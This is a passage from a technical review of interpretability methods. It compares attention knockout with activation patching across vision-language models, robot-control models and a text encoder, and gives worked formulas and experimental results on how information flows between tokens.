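- image to question, which the block cuts by stopping the question positions from reading the image
- question to last position
- image to last position.

The first two together form a relay, and the third is the direct alternative.

Under a causal mask, image positions can't attend to a question that comes after them, so their vectors are the same whatever the question is. The model can only pick out the part of the image relevant to the question when later positions attend to the image.

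A drop after blocking a set of patches shows that something in the set matters, but not which patch. Even a single patch's position does not reliably indicate what content it carries, because the image encoder's own attention has already mixed information between patches. Blocking hundreds of positions can also shift far more attention to the remaining ones than blocking a word does. A later section covers this side effect.

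### Two stages from image to question

Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in 2024. The six types of question ranged from "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" to "Are there either women or men that are running?", with 570 to 1,000 questions of each type. Their main results come from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, with nine-layer windows:

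| Blocked route | Layers where it mattered | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0–4 | about −60% on average |
| Image to question | around 10 | about −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | middle | up to about −30% for questions like the one about the door |
| Image to last position | none for most types | negligible, apart from a slight drop for one type |

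To find out why blocking the first route caused two drops, Zhang and colleagues divided the patches into those that contained an object named in the question and the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question positions first receive information about the whole image and then about the relevant details.

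The two sets of patches can differ in size, so the first drop may partly reflect how many edges each block removed. A few patches with unusually large vectors might also hold information about the whole image. Excluding these (3.3 of the 576 patches on average) did not change the pattern.

The two stages occurred in the same order in the other three models, but the sizes of the drops differed. The first drop was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. In the model built on Llama 3, blocking the whole image produced only one drop, and the two stages appeared only when object patches and other patches were blocked separately. Wide windows also merged the two drops into one.

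The wording of a question affects which of its tokens relay the information. When the answer options came at the end, as in "wood or metal?", blocking the last position from attending to the correct option lowered the answer's probability, while blocking the rest of the question had little effect. Blocking the wrong option raised the probability. When the options came earlier, as in "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", blocking the correct one had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because an option in the middle of a question can't gather information from the words that follow it.

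If the text tokens contain the relevant image information by the middle layers, later layers should work without the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed them from the last 20 layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on six question-answering datasets stayed the same, and the model took about 40% less time to answer.

Another experiment replaced the image with detailed captions and used Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5 was trained. Information then flowed directly from the captions to the last position in lower layers. The lack of a direct route may therefore be specific to image tokens, but it could also result from the changes that training on images made to the model's parameters.

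### When the image and the text conflict

*Instruction Anchor* used 2,000 prompts in which an image and a text passage supported different answers. Each included an instruction to use one or the other, such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content." The study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, two open models from 2025, and blocked attention in windows of three layers.

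A drop in the instructed answer's probability could mean that the model switched to the competing answer or that it became less sure of everything. The study therefore kept only the words for the two answers, with up to ten synonyms each, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. With $P$ for the rescaled distribution before the block, $\tilde P$ for the one after it and $Y_p$ for the instructed answer, the measure is:

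$$I = \operatorname{sign}\big[\tilde P(Y_p) - P(Y_p)\big] \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \tilde P)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose each answer is one word, and a block lowers the probability of the instructed answer from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises that of the other from 0.2 to 0.5. The divergence is 0.19, and the sign is negative because the instructed answer became less likely, so $I = -0.19$. If both answers instead lose half their probability to an unrelated word, $I$ is zero. The measure captures only shifts between the two answers, so it can miss a block that damages the output in general.

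Blocking the instruction from attending to the image or the passage caused a large negative shift. Blocking the generated words from attending directly to the image or the passage changed very little. When the model had to follow the image, blocking the passage from attending to the image had a much smaller effect than blocking the instruction from doing so.

The instruction comes just before the output, so it might collect information only because of its position. To test this, the study compared the words that name the source to follow with the words that set the answer's format, such as "Answer the question with a single word." Only the words naming the source mattered much. This held when the researchers swapped the two groups and when they inserted a long, general system prompt. The main pattern also held with other wordings of the instruction and in two other models, InternVL3-14B and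 DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny.

The study then applied the logit lens to the instruction positions. In early layers, the instructed answer scored higher than its competitor about half the time, as expected by chance. In deeper layers, it scored higher in over 95% of cases. The study concludes that the model resolves the conflict at the instruction tokens and then passes the result on.

In support of this, blocking the generated words from reading the instruction in deep layers sharply reduced how often the model used the right source. But that block also removes the instruction, so the model can't know which source to use. A second test gives better support: the model still followed the instruction when the generated words were blocked from reading the instructed source directly in the same layers.

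Much of this process seems to depend on a small share of the attention heads. When the researchers set the outputs of 40 selected heads to zero at the instruction positions, the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text instruction fell by around 60%, while zeroing random heads had little effect. The 40 heads are about 5% of the model's heads, though the abstract describes them as 5% of the identified heads, which would be far fewer than 40. Zeroing 30 heads barely changed general ability, with accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test falling from 68.3% to 66.9%.

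### Counting the answers that a block repairs

*Back to the Question* used knockout to find out how irrelevant images mislead a model. Each of its 9,052 multiple-choice questions concerns one image, and the researchers added up to five irrelevant images as distractors. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the answer options. By this standard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy across five benchmarks fell from 70.7% without distractors to 51.4% with five.

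The model could usually identify which image to use, and naming it in the prompt did not restore the lost accuracy. Longer input explains only part of the loss. On a more lenient measure, which averages over the rotations, five real distractors lowered the score by 13.1 points, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 2.4.

The knockout experiments used two groups of questions. The model answered 2,323 correctly without distractors but not with them (the broken answers), and 4,118 correctly in both cases (the preserved answers). The repair rate is the share of broken answers that a block makes correct again, and the damage rate is the share of preserved answers that it makes wrong. The table gives both, with 95% confidence intervals for the repair rates:

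| Blocked route | Repaired, layers 0–8 | Repaired, layers 9–17 | Repaired, layers 18–27 | Repaired, all 28 layers | Damaged, layers 9–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors to all other positions | 34% (32–36) | 56% (54–58) | 7% (6–8) | 76% (74–77) | 5% |
| Distractors to the text after the images | 19% (18–21) | 47% (45–49) | 7% (6–8) | 57% (55–59) | 5% |
| Distractors to the last position | 3% (3–4) | 3% (3–4) | 4% (3–4) | 3% (3–4) | 2% |
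| All earlier input to each image | 29% (27–31) | 10% (9–12) | 3% (2–4) | 12% (11–13) | 57% |

#### Why a repair is strong evidence

Many kinds of disturbance can make a correct answer wrong, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the blocked route carried useful information. A disturbance is much less likely to make a wrong answer right. Requiring a correct answer under every rotation of the options makes a lucky correction even less likely, because a model guessing among four options would pass all four rotations only once in 256 tries on average. If a block corrects many answers and spoils few, the blocked route was probably harmful.

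Both rates are needed to judge a block. On the BLINK benchmark, blocking attention from each image to all earlier input repaired 53% of the broken answers but damaged 46% of the preserved ones. By repair rate alone, this would have looked like one of the best blocks.

Blocking attention from the text to the distractors in layers 9–17 repaired roughly 1,090 answers and damaged about 210. Blocking it only from the last position repaired 3%, so the harm seems to travel mainly through the question and the other text before that position.

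However, a repair doesn't show what kind of harm the route did. The distractors may have added misleading content or drawn attention away from the relevant image, and blocking them would correct either problem. The relevant image received 57–66% of the question tokens' attention to images when there was one distractor, but only 23–39% when there were five.

#### How the blocks overlap

Of the answers repaired by blocking distractors from the text in layers 9–17, 92% were also repaired by blocking distractors from all other positions. A large overlap is expected because the second block includes every edge of the first. About 13% of the broken answers were repaired only by the wider block, perhaps because information from distractors can also pass through the relevant image. Another 4% were repaired only by the narrower block, so cutting more edges sometimes undid a repair.

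About a quarter of the broken answers stayed wrong even when the distractors were blocked from all other positions in every layer. The distractors still took up space in the sequence, and the markers around them remained, so the prompt still differed from one with a single image.

Blocking each image's access to earlier input imitates an existing method for limiting information exchange between images. The block also cuts the relevant image off from the start of the prompt, so some of its 57% damage may be unrelated to that exchange. In layers 0–8, this block repaired more answers than blocking the flow from the distractors to the text did, so the flow to the text dominates only from the middle layers on.

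The study also fine-tuned the model on prompts with distractors, which raised accuracy with five distractors to 64.1%, or 67.0% with an extra training term that rewarded giving the same answers with and without distractors. Both versions attended less to distractors in layers 9–17. This fits the knockout results, although fine-tuning may have helped in other ways too.

### Routes to a robot's actions

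Robot-control models add a third group of positions, the action tokens, from which the model produces movements. Shi and colleagues compared two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per set. OpenVLA has a causal mask and places the image before the text. In π0.5, image and text positions can attend to each other.

Their prompt-stage blocks differ accordingly. In OpenVLA, the block stops the text from reading the image, and in π0.5 it stops image and text from reading each other. The action tokens can still read both directly. The generation-stage blocks instead stop the action tokens from reading the image or the text after the model has processed the prompt normally. These are the success rates with each block in all layers:

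| Model | Blocked route | Long tasks | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Image to text (prompt stage) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Text to actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Image to actions | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Between image and text (prompt stage) | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
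| π0.5 | Text to actions | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Image to actions | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Between image and text, and text to actions | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

When OpenVLA's text positions couldn't read the image, the robot always failed, even though the action tokens could still read the image directly. As in the LLaVA models, the text positions apparently need to gather visual information first. Because they hold visual information as well as language, the robot's failure when the action tokens couldn't read the text doesn't measure how much OpenVLA relies on language. Unlike LLaVA's last position, OpenVLA's action tokens also need to read the image directly.

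#### Instructions that travel through the image

For π0.5, blocking attention from the actions to the text did almost no harm on three of the four task sets. On the goal tasks, success stayed at 96.5% when the actions couldn't attend to the text, but fell to 10.5% when the image couldn't attend to it either. The instruction probably reached the actions through the image positions, which had attended to it during prompt processing. If so, the relay runs in the opposite direction from the one in LLaVA. Shi and colleagues instead conclude that the model depends mainly on the visual route, which limits the role of language.

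The goal tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. The set has ten tasks, so the 10.5% success rate is about what a robot would achieve by always doing the same one. On the spatial tasks, π0.5 succeeded 70.5% of the time with the same double block, which suggests that it can often infer the task from the scene.

On the long tasks, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking the flow from text to actions unexpectedly raised it to 71.5%. Text vectors that the model computed without access to the image seem to have led to wrong actions. On the object tasks, however, adding the second block lowered success from 71.5% to 46.0%.

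Success rates can exaggerate the effect of a block on each action, because a robot acts many times in a row. If a task needs 100 correct actions and a block lowers the chance that each is correct from 99.9% to 97%, the success rate falls from about 90% to about 5% (assuming that errors are independent and can't be corrected).

### How model design changes the route

In the LLaVA models, Qwen2.5-VL, and InternVL3, which all use a causal mask, image information mainly reaches the text first and the output later, but at different depths. The second LLaVA stage centres on layer 10 of 40, while the most harmful distractor route in Qwen2.5-VL lies around the middle, in layers 9–17 of 28. The last position's attention to the question also peaks in that range, at layer 14, so the distractor experiment can't show that one stage comes before the other.

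The direction of attention matters more than the depth. When an image comes before an instruction, a causal mask prevents image positions from attending to the instruction, so only text positions can combine the two. In π0.5, image positions can also attend to the instruction and combine it with the image, and the action positions seem to get the combined information from the image positions.

Whether a model uses a direct route from image to output may also depend on the output required. Most of the evidence against a direct route comes from short answers. According to *Back to the Question*, Kaduri and colleagues (2025) found that models describing an image store its overall content in the text tokens but read fine details directly from the image tokens. The caption test in *Instruction Anchor* found no direct dependence on the image tokens, but it blocked only three layers, so the model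 could have read the details in other layers. Robot actions need precise positions, which may be why both robot models depend on reading the image directly. Applying the same blocks to one model for both a one-word answer and a detailed description would show how much of the difference comes from the output.

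## What blocking shows that activation patching misses, and the reverse

Attention knockout can show that an answer depends on one position reading another, but not what information it reads there. Activation patching can identify that information, but only if it differs between two prompts. When Khan and colleagues applied both methods to Laya, the results agreed closely on where Laya reads the names of its answer options. Patching gave no sign that Laya also reads the descriptions, but knockout showed that it does.

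### Two different questions

Take the two prompts from the earlier patching example. $A$ is "The Eiffel Tower is in", $B$ is "The Colosseum is in", and $o$ is "Paris", the answer to $A$. If researchers copy the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ from the run on $A$ into the run on $B$, the patching effect is the rise in the probability of "Paris":

$$P\big(o \mid B,\; x_t^{\ell} \leftarrow x_t^{\ell}(A)\big) - P(o \mid B)$$

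A knockout needs only prompt $A$. If researchers stop target $t$ from reading source $s$ in layer $\ell$, the blocking effect is the fall in that probability:

$$P(o \mid A) - P\big(o \mid A,\; e_{t,s}^{\ell} \leftarrow -\infty\big)$$

Activation patching has a large effect if the difference between the two prompts' activations at the patched position and layer is enough to change the output, while blocking has a large effect if the output depends on the blocked attention between token positions.

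Patching can also run in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call it denoising when researchers copy a state from an intact run into a damaged one, and noising when they copy a damaged state into an intact run. They compare the two on small circuits with two components, here called X and Y. The table adds blocking, which should behave like noising because it also starts from an intact run:

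| Intervention | The answer needs both X and Y | Either X or Y is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Copy intact X into a damaged run (denoising) | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Copy damaged X into an intact run (noising) | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| Block the reading of X | Breaks the answer | No effect |

Noising supplies information that points to another answer, such as "Rome", while blocking only removes information.

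Trained models do contain components that are sufficient but unnecessary. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring the keys and values in one attention layer was enough to recover a copying task, although the model didn't need that layer because an earlier one had already written the answer into the residual stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching any one of several redundant components can flip a decision even when removing any one of them can't. (The proof concerns edits to a model's weights, not blocked attention, but the reasoning about redundancy is the same.)

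### Causal tracing

Geva and colleagues contrasted knockout with causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find out where GPT-2 XL stores facts. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and record all internal vectors and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject tokens, which lowers that probability.
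3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded vectors, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

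Geva and colleagues say that causal tracing tests where information is located, while knockout tests where it moves. The two methods give consistent results. By layer 15 of 48, the last subject token holds much of the information needed for the answer, and in the middle and upper layers, attention carries it to the last position. Causal tracing alone would not show that this transfer is direct, because the restored vector could also affect the answer through any token in between.

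The results of activation patching also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. The peak in patching effect at the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise, and it hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Attention knockout avoids this choice because it doesn't use a second prompt.

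### Both methods on one model

Laya is an encoder, so it has no causal mask and its tokens can attend in both directions. It formats each answer option as "name: description" with a marker token in front, and scores the option from the vector at that marker. It has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

In one type of question, Laya sorts a message under "billing", "technical" or "other", each of which has a one-sentence description. Khan and colleagues moved each name to the next option's description, so "billing" now labels the description of technical problems and "other" labels the billing description. If Laya chooses "billing" for a message about an invoice, it has followed the name instead of the description.

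The released version did this on 52.7% of 951 questions, and v1, a version that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned, did it on 58.8%. They ran the interventions on a sample of 320 questions, where v1's rate was 66.9%. They chose the components to study using questions about departments and topics, and tested whether the findings carried over to held-out questions about hardware failures and sentiment.

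#### The blocks

The block described earlier, which stopped v1's markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14–17, lowered this rate to 16.2% (95% confidence interval 12.6–20.7%). The effect carried over to the held-out questions:

| What the markers could not read | Layers | Name followed, held-out questions | Correct with the original names, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | none | 75.0% | 90.3% |
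| Own name | 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Own name | all | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Own description | 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Own description | all | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The message | all | 71.2% | 90.3% |
| The question | 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Other options | 14–17 | 71.9% | 90.3% |

The unchanged accuracy with the original names is a good sign that the block did not simply damage the model. On the held-out questions, v1 also chose the option with the correct description 77.5% of the time, up from 23.1%, which general damage would be unlikely to cause.

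Blocking the other edges, which served as controls, changed little, but Laya may still use those sources indirectly. It can't sort a message without its content, yet accuracy stayed at 90.3% when the markers could not attend to the message in any layer. The content probably reaches the markers through the name and description tokens, which can attend to the message. Khan and colleagues did not confirm this route, because they did not block attention from those tokens to the message.

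#### The patches

For patching, Khan and colleagues ran v1 on each question with the original names and again with the swapped names. They copied vectors from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. The measure is how much of the correct option's lead over its best competitor returned:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\text{patched lead} - \text{swapped lead}}{\text{original lead} - \text{swapped lead}}$$

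A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. On the held-out questions, the results were:

| Vectors copied after layer | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Description tokens | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

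Repairing the markers early has little effect because information from the swapped names still reaches them in later layers, while repairing the names late has no effect because that information has already reached the markers. The transfer therefore happens where the first row rises and the second falls, mostly in layers 16 and 17, which are inside the blocked window.

The two methods also agree that layer 16 matters most. Marker restoration jumps from 0.14 to 0.70 between layers 15 and 16. When Khan and colleagues blocked one layer at a time, layer 16 had the largest effect, lowering the rate by 41.2 points. They conclude that the markers read the name redundantly across several layers. But blocking layer 16 alone produces about four fifths of the 50.7-point effect of blocking all four layers, so the reading seems fairly concentrated.

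After layer 16, the restoration values for markers and names add up to 1.36, so they are not shares of a whole. Name restoration is also slightly incomplete, because Khan and colleagues could copy only names with the same number of tokens in both runs, which covered 86% of the options.

### A channel that patching missed

Patching alone could miss the descriptions' effect on v1, since patching the description tokens restored at most 0.05 of the lead in any layer. But blocking the markers from reading those tokens in layers 14–17 raised the rate of following the name on held-out questions from 75.0% to 90.6%, so the descriptions had been shifting some answers in the right direction.

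Patching missed this because the descriptions have the same text in both runs, so copying their vectors replaces one state with a nearly equivalent one. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that handle the person, but not those that recognise a question about political leaders, because both prompts contain one. To trace the "is the leader of" relation, researchers would need a second prompt that changes it. Similarly, patching could probably have found Laya's description channel if the second input had changed the descriptions.

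#### The outvoted reading

Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned Laya on extra copies of some questions with the names changed. Some copies used neutral names, such as letters or numbers, and others shifted the real names onto the wrong descriptions. Laya still followed the name 51.6% of the time after training with neutral names alone, but only 6.8% of the time after training with shifted names alone.

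They made two such name-randomised versions. One used the same four types of question as v1. The other, like the plain fine-tune it is paired with, was trained only on departments and topics. The table shows how often each version followed the swapped name:

| Version | No block | Names blocked, layers 14–17 | Descriptions blocked, layers 14–17 | Descriptions blocked, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
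| Released | 54.1% | 28.1% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| v1 | 66.9% | 16.2% | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| v1, name-randomised | 11.2% | 4.7% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Two question types | 64.4% | 17.5% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Two question types, name-randomised | 15.9% | 8.4% | 58.1% | 68.8% |

The answers of the two name-randomised versions suggested that they had mostly stopped following names. But when attention from their markers to the descriptions was blocked in layers 14–17, they followed the name on 56–58% of questions. Khan and colleagues conclude that training left the name channel in place and strengthened the description channel until it outweighed the name channel.

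These versions may also use the names mostly as a fallback for when the descriptions are missing. But the names must have decided at least a few answers in normal use, because blocking them lowered the rate even with the descriptions available (third column of the table).

Patching did partly detect the name channel here. In both name-randomised versions, clean marker vectors restored half the lead by layer 13 or 16, depending on the questions. A restoration value can be computed only if the swap changed the lead, so the names still had some effect. But the value is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large that effect was.

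A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, shows that the name-randomised v1 could clearly use names. With every description deleted from the input, it still chose correctly on 83.0% of questions with their original names. Blocking attention also shows that its markers read the names in roughly the same layers as before.

Khan and colleagues copied parameters from the name-randomised v1 into plain v1. Copying layers 0–13 lowered the held-out rate from 75.0% to 35.0%, and copying layers 14–27 lowered it to 35.6%, so the training differences between the two versions aren't confined to the layers where the markers read the names.

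### When either source is enough

Blocking, in turn, misses the redundant sources mentioned earlier. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that all interventions of this kind systematically miss causes in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same result.

Laya's names and descriptions are an example whenever they agree. These are v1's accuracies on all 951 questions with the original names:

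| What the markers could read of the names | Descriptions in the input | Descriptions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| Nothing in layers 14–17 | 86.5% | 61.5% |
| Nothing in any layer | 86.3% | 12.7% |

Removing either source lowers accuracy by at most a few points, while removing both lowers it to below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. A researcher who tested only ordinary questions and removed only one source at a time might conclude that v1 depends on neither.

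The middle row also narrows the original finding. Blocking layers 14–17 removes most of the name's influence when the name and the description conflict. But without a description, v1 still gets 61.5% right, so a good deal of information about the names can reach the markers in other layers. Layers 14–17 seem to matter most for deciding between two competing sources.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem, in which backup attention heads become active only after another head stops working. They cite an estimate that the backup heads make up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original head looks less important than it is, though it usually still appears to matter. The problem affects both noising and blocking.

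### Attention weights and single heads

Khan and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the same edges from attention weights alone. Across 13 overlapping four-layer windows, blocking the edges from the markers to their own names tended to lower the rate of following the name more in windows where the markers attended more to those names (rank correlation 0.73). Because neighbouring windows share two layers, this is weaker evidence than 13 independent points would be.

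Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. One head in layer 16 gave 71.8% of its attention to the name, and replacing its output with its average lowered the rate by 8.8 points. A head in layer 15 gave the name almost no attention, and replacing its output had the same effect.

The contrast between 0.73 and 0.01 is a somewhat unfair test of the attention weights, because the two comparisons use different interventions. Blocking name edges only stops heads from reading the names, while replacing a head's output removes everything the head does. The head in layer 15 may process information about the name that other heads have already collected. Blocking the name edges in one head at a time would be a closer match.

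Removing whole heads was also much less selective than the edge block. Replacing the outputs of the 80 most influential heads lowered the rate from 75.0% to 29.4% on the held-out questions, but accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9% on the full sample. The edge block achieved a lower rate with almost no loss of accuracy.

All of this comes from one preprint about a single 421-million-parameter encoder. Language models wrote and labelled the questions, which cover four familiar subjects and average 101 tokens including the options. Khan and colleagues point out that information may take other routes in longer inputs, because two thirds of Laya's layers can only attend to tokens within 64 positions on either side.

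Khan and colleagues also recorded 12 predictions before running the experiments, and 9 were wrong. For example, they expected the markers to read names in layers 0–7, but blocking those layers changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. No third party time-stamped the predictions, but reporting so many failures makes it less likely that they fitted the account to what they hoped to find. These errors also show that intuition is a poor guide to where such reading takes place.

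### Finding out what moved

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* shows what patching can add when researchers design the prompts carefully. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and has to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The study copied vectors between runs that differed in both the image and the question. It arranged each pair so that the letter in the output would reveal what the copied vector contained:

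| What the copied vector contained | Letter the model would then give |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | The first run's letter |
| The location of the answer | The second image's letter at the first run's location |
| The requested shape | The second image's letter inside the first run's shape |
| The layout of the image | The second image's letter where the first layout had the second run's shape |
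| Nothing relevant | The second run's own letter |

The answer comes directly after a colon. Copying the vector at the colon had almost no effect up to layer 20 of 36. In layers 23–29, the model gave the letter at the first run's location, and from layer 30 it usually gave the first run's letter. The colon position therefore holds a location in earlier layers and the answer only in later ones. Knockout could not have distinguished these two stages, because blocking removes whatever the source contains.

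Patching can also separate the effects of queries and keys. The study identified heads that act at the token naming the requested shape and match that shape to a panel. Copying the queries of eight heads transferred the requested shape in 81.0% of cases, and giving eight heads the first image's keys transferred the layout in 83.1%. Doing both transferred the location in 95.0%.

The study then used blocking to test whether 16 other heads, which it calls relay heads, are needed to carry the location to the colon. When these heads could not read the text from the colon, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when the study blocked random heads, so the answer depends on the relay heads reading the text. Copying the values they read made the model answer from the first run's location in 87.5% of cases, which shows that they carry the location.

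A further test covered both steps of the route together. The study transferred a location at the shape token and let only the relay heads pick up the result, and the model answered from that location 89.0% of the time. Testing the complete route matters because, as Mueller points out, each step in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. Her ducking depended on the boulder and her survival depended on her ducking, but her survival didn't depend on the boulder, since without it she would have been safe anyway.

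### Choosing a method

| | Attention knockout | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed | One | Usually two, often with matching token positions |
| What a large effect shows | The output depends on this reading | The copied difference is enough to move the output |
| Information common to both prompts | Can reveal that the model uses it | Leaves it undetected |
| Content of the information | Not identified | Identified, if the prompts isolate it |
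| Direct and indirect routes | Can block them separately | Usually mixed together |
| Attention weights | Always changed at the target | Often close to normal |

Path patching partly avoids mixing routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) replaced one head's output with its output on another prompt and held all other attention heads at their original outputs. It recorded the resulting value at a chosen receiver, such as the query of a later head, and patched only that value into a final run. This excludes every route that passes through another head in between. Path patching still needs a second prompt, so it can't reveal a channel that carries the same content in both prompts.

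How well patching preserves normal attention depends on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Nanda studied heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of a sentence and normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. When they swapped one name for another, the heads attended in the same way, with the two names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads gave the two names similar shares of attention, 26% and 21%.

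*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measured how much of a patch's effect passes through changes in attention weights. When the study copied whole vectors but froze all the attention weights, 90% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the content the heads carried, not from where they attended.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because it keeps the model closer to its normal states. This advice is sound when researchers know which information they want to trace. It works less well when they don't yet know which information the model uses, because they can only patch a difference they have thought to create. In Laya, researchers would have had to suspect that the descriptions mattered before patching could show it.

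## Where the blocked attention goes

When attention knockout blocks some source positions, the attention weight they held goes to the positions that stay open. Part of a measured drop may therefore come from the larger contributions of these open positions rather than from lost information. The size of this side effect depends mostly on whether the blocked positions include an attention sink, which is usually the first token.

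### One head before and after a block

Take one head and one target, and let $A$ be the total weight that the blocked sources $B$ held in the normal run. The block removes their exponentials from the softmax's denominator, which shrinks to $1-A$ times its former size. Each remaining weight becomes:

$$\alpha'_s = \frac{\alpha_s}{1-A}$$

Within that layer, the head's remaining attention weights all grow by the same factor, so the blocked attention goes to the other sources in proportion to the weight each already had.

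To see what happens to the head's output, write $\mu_B$ for the mean value vector of the blocked sources and $\mu_R$ for that of the remaining ones, both weighted by attention:

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{s \in B} \alpha_s v_s, \qquad \mu_R = \frac{1}{1-A}\sum_{s \notin B} \alpha_s v_s$$

Leaving out the output matrix $W_O$, the head normally produces $A\mu_B + (1-A)\mu_R$, and with the block it produces $\mu_R$. The difference is:

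$$\mu_R - \big[A\mu_B + (1-A)\mu_R\big] = A(\mu_R - \mu_B) = -A\mu_B + A\mu_R$$

The term $-A\mu_B$ is the loss of the contribution that the researchers meant to remove, and $A\mu_R$ is the side effect. Value zeroing, which the next section covers, produces only the loss. The formula is exact only in the first blocked layer, because the scores may change in later layers.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derived the same identity with the opposite sign. They wanted to know how many tokens a model really uses, so they kept only the $N$ tokens with the highest weights in every head, in every layer and at every target position. In one version they left the kept weights as they were, and in the other they rescaled them to sum to one, as knockout does. They then looked for the smallest $N$ that raised the average prediction loss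 by at most 5% on texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Model | Tokens needed, weights left as they were | Tokens needed, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

Rescaling reduced the damage in these cases, so it isn't always a defect of the method. It brings the output closer to normal when $\mu_R - \mu_B$ is shorter than $\mu_B$. This happens, for example, if all value vectors share a large common component. Removing a source also removes some of that component, and rescaling restores it.

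Rescaling can also increase the number of tokens a model needs. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by weight times the length of the value vector, Mistral-7B needed 11 tokens with rescaling and 9 without to keep the rise in loss within 10%. Their experiments cut the tokens with the least weight, whereas a knockout study chooses tokens for their role in the prompt, and those may have a lot of weight.

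### An example with four sources

Suppose a head at the last position gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token, 0.20 to the subject, 0.06 to the relation and 0.04 to the last position itself. The prompt here has some other token in front of the subject. Two different blocks give these weights:

| Source | Normal | Subject blocked | First token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0 |
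| Subject | 0.20 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Relation | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Last position | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.133 |

Blocking the subject multiplies the other weights by 1.25, and blocking the first token multiplies them by 3.33.

Now suppose the first token is a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, the other three value vectors have length 1, and all four are mutually perpendicular. Blocking the subject removes 0.20 of subject content. Most of the freed weight goes to the sink, where it adds little because the sink's value vector is so short. No other source's contribution grows by more than 0.02, so the effect is close to what the researchers intended.

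Blocking the first token removes only 0.07 of content but adds 0.47 from the subject, 0.14 from the relation and 0.09 from the last position. The head's output becomes about three times as long, although the model has lost hardly any information. Whether this hurts the answer depends on the head. Here, blocking amplifies the subject, which might help. In a head that normally contributes little to this prompt, it would amplify whatever the head picks up.

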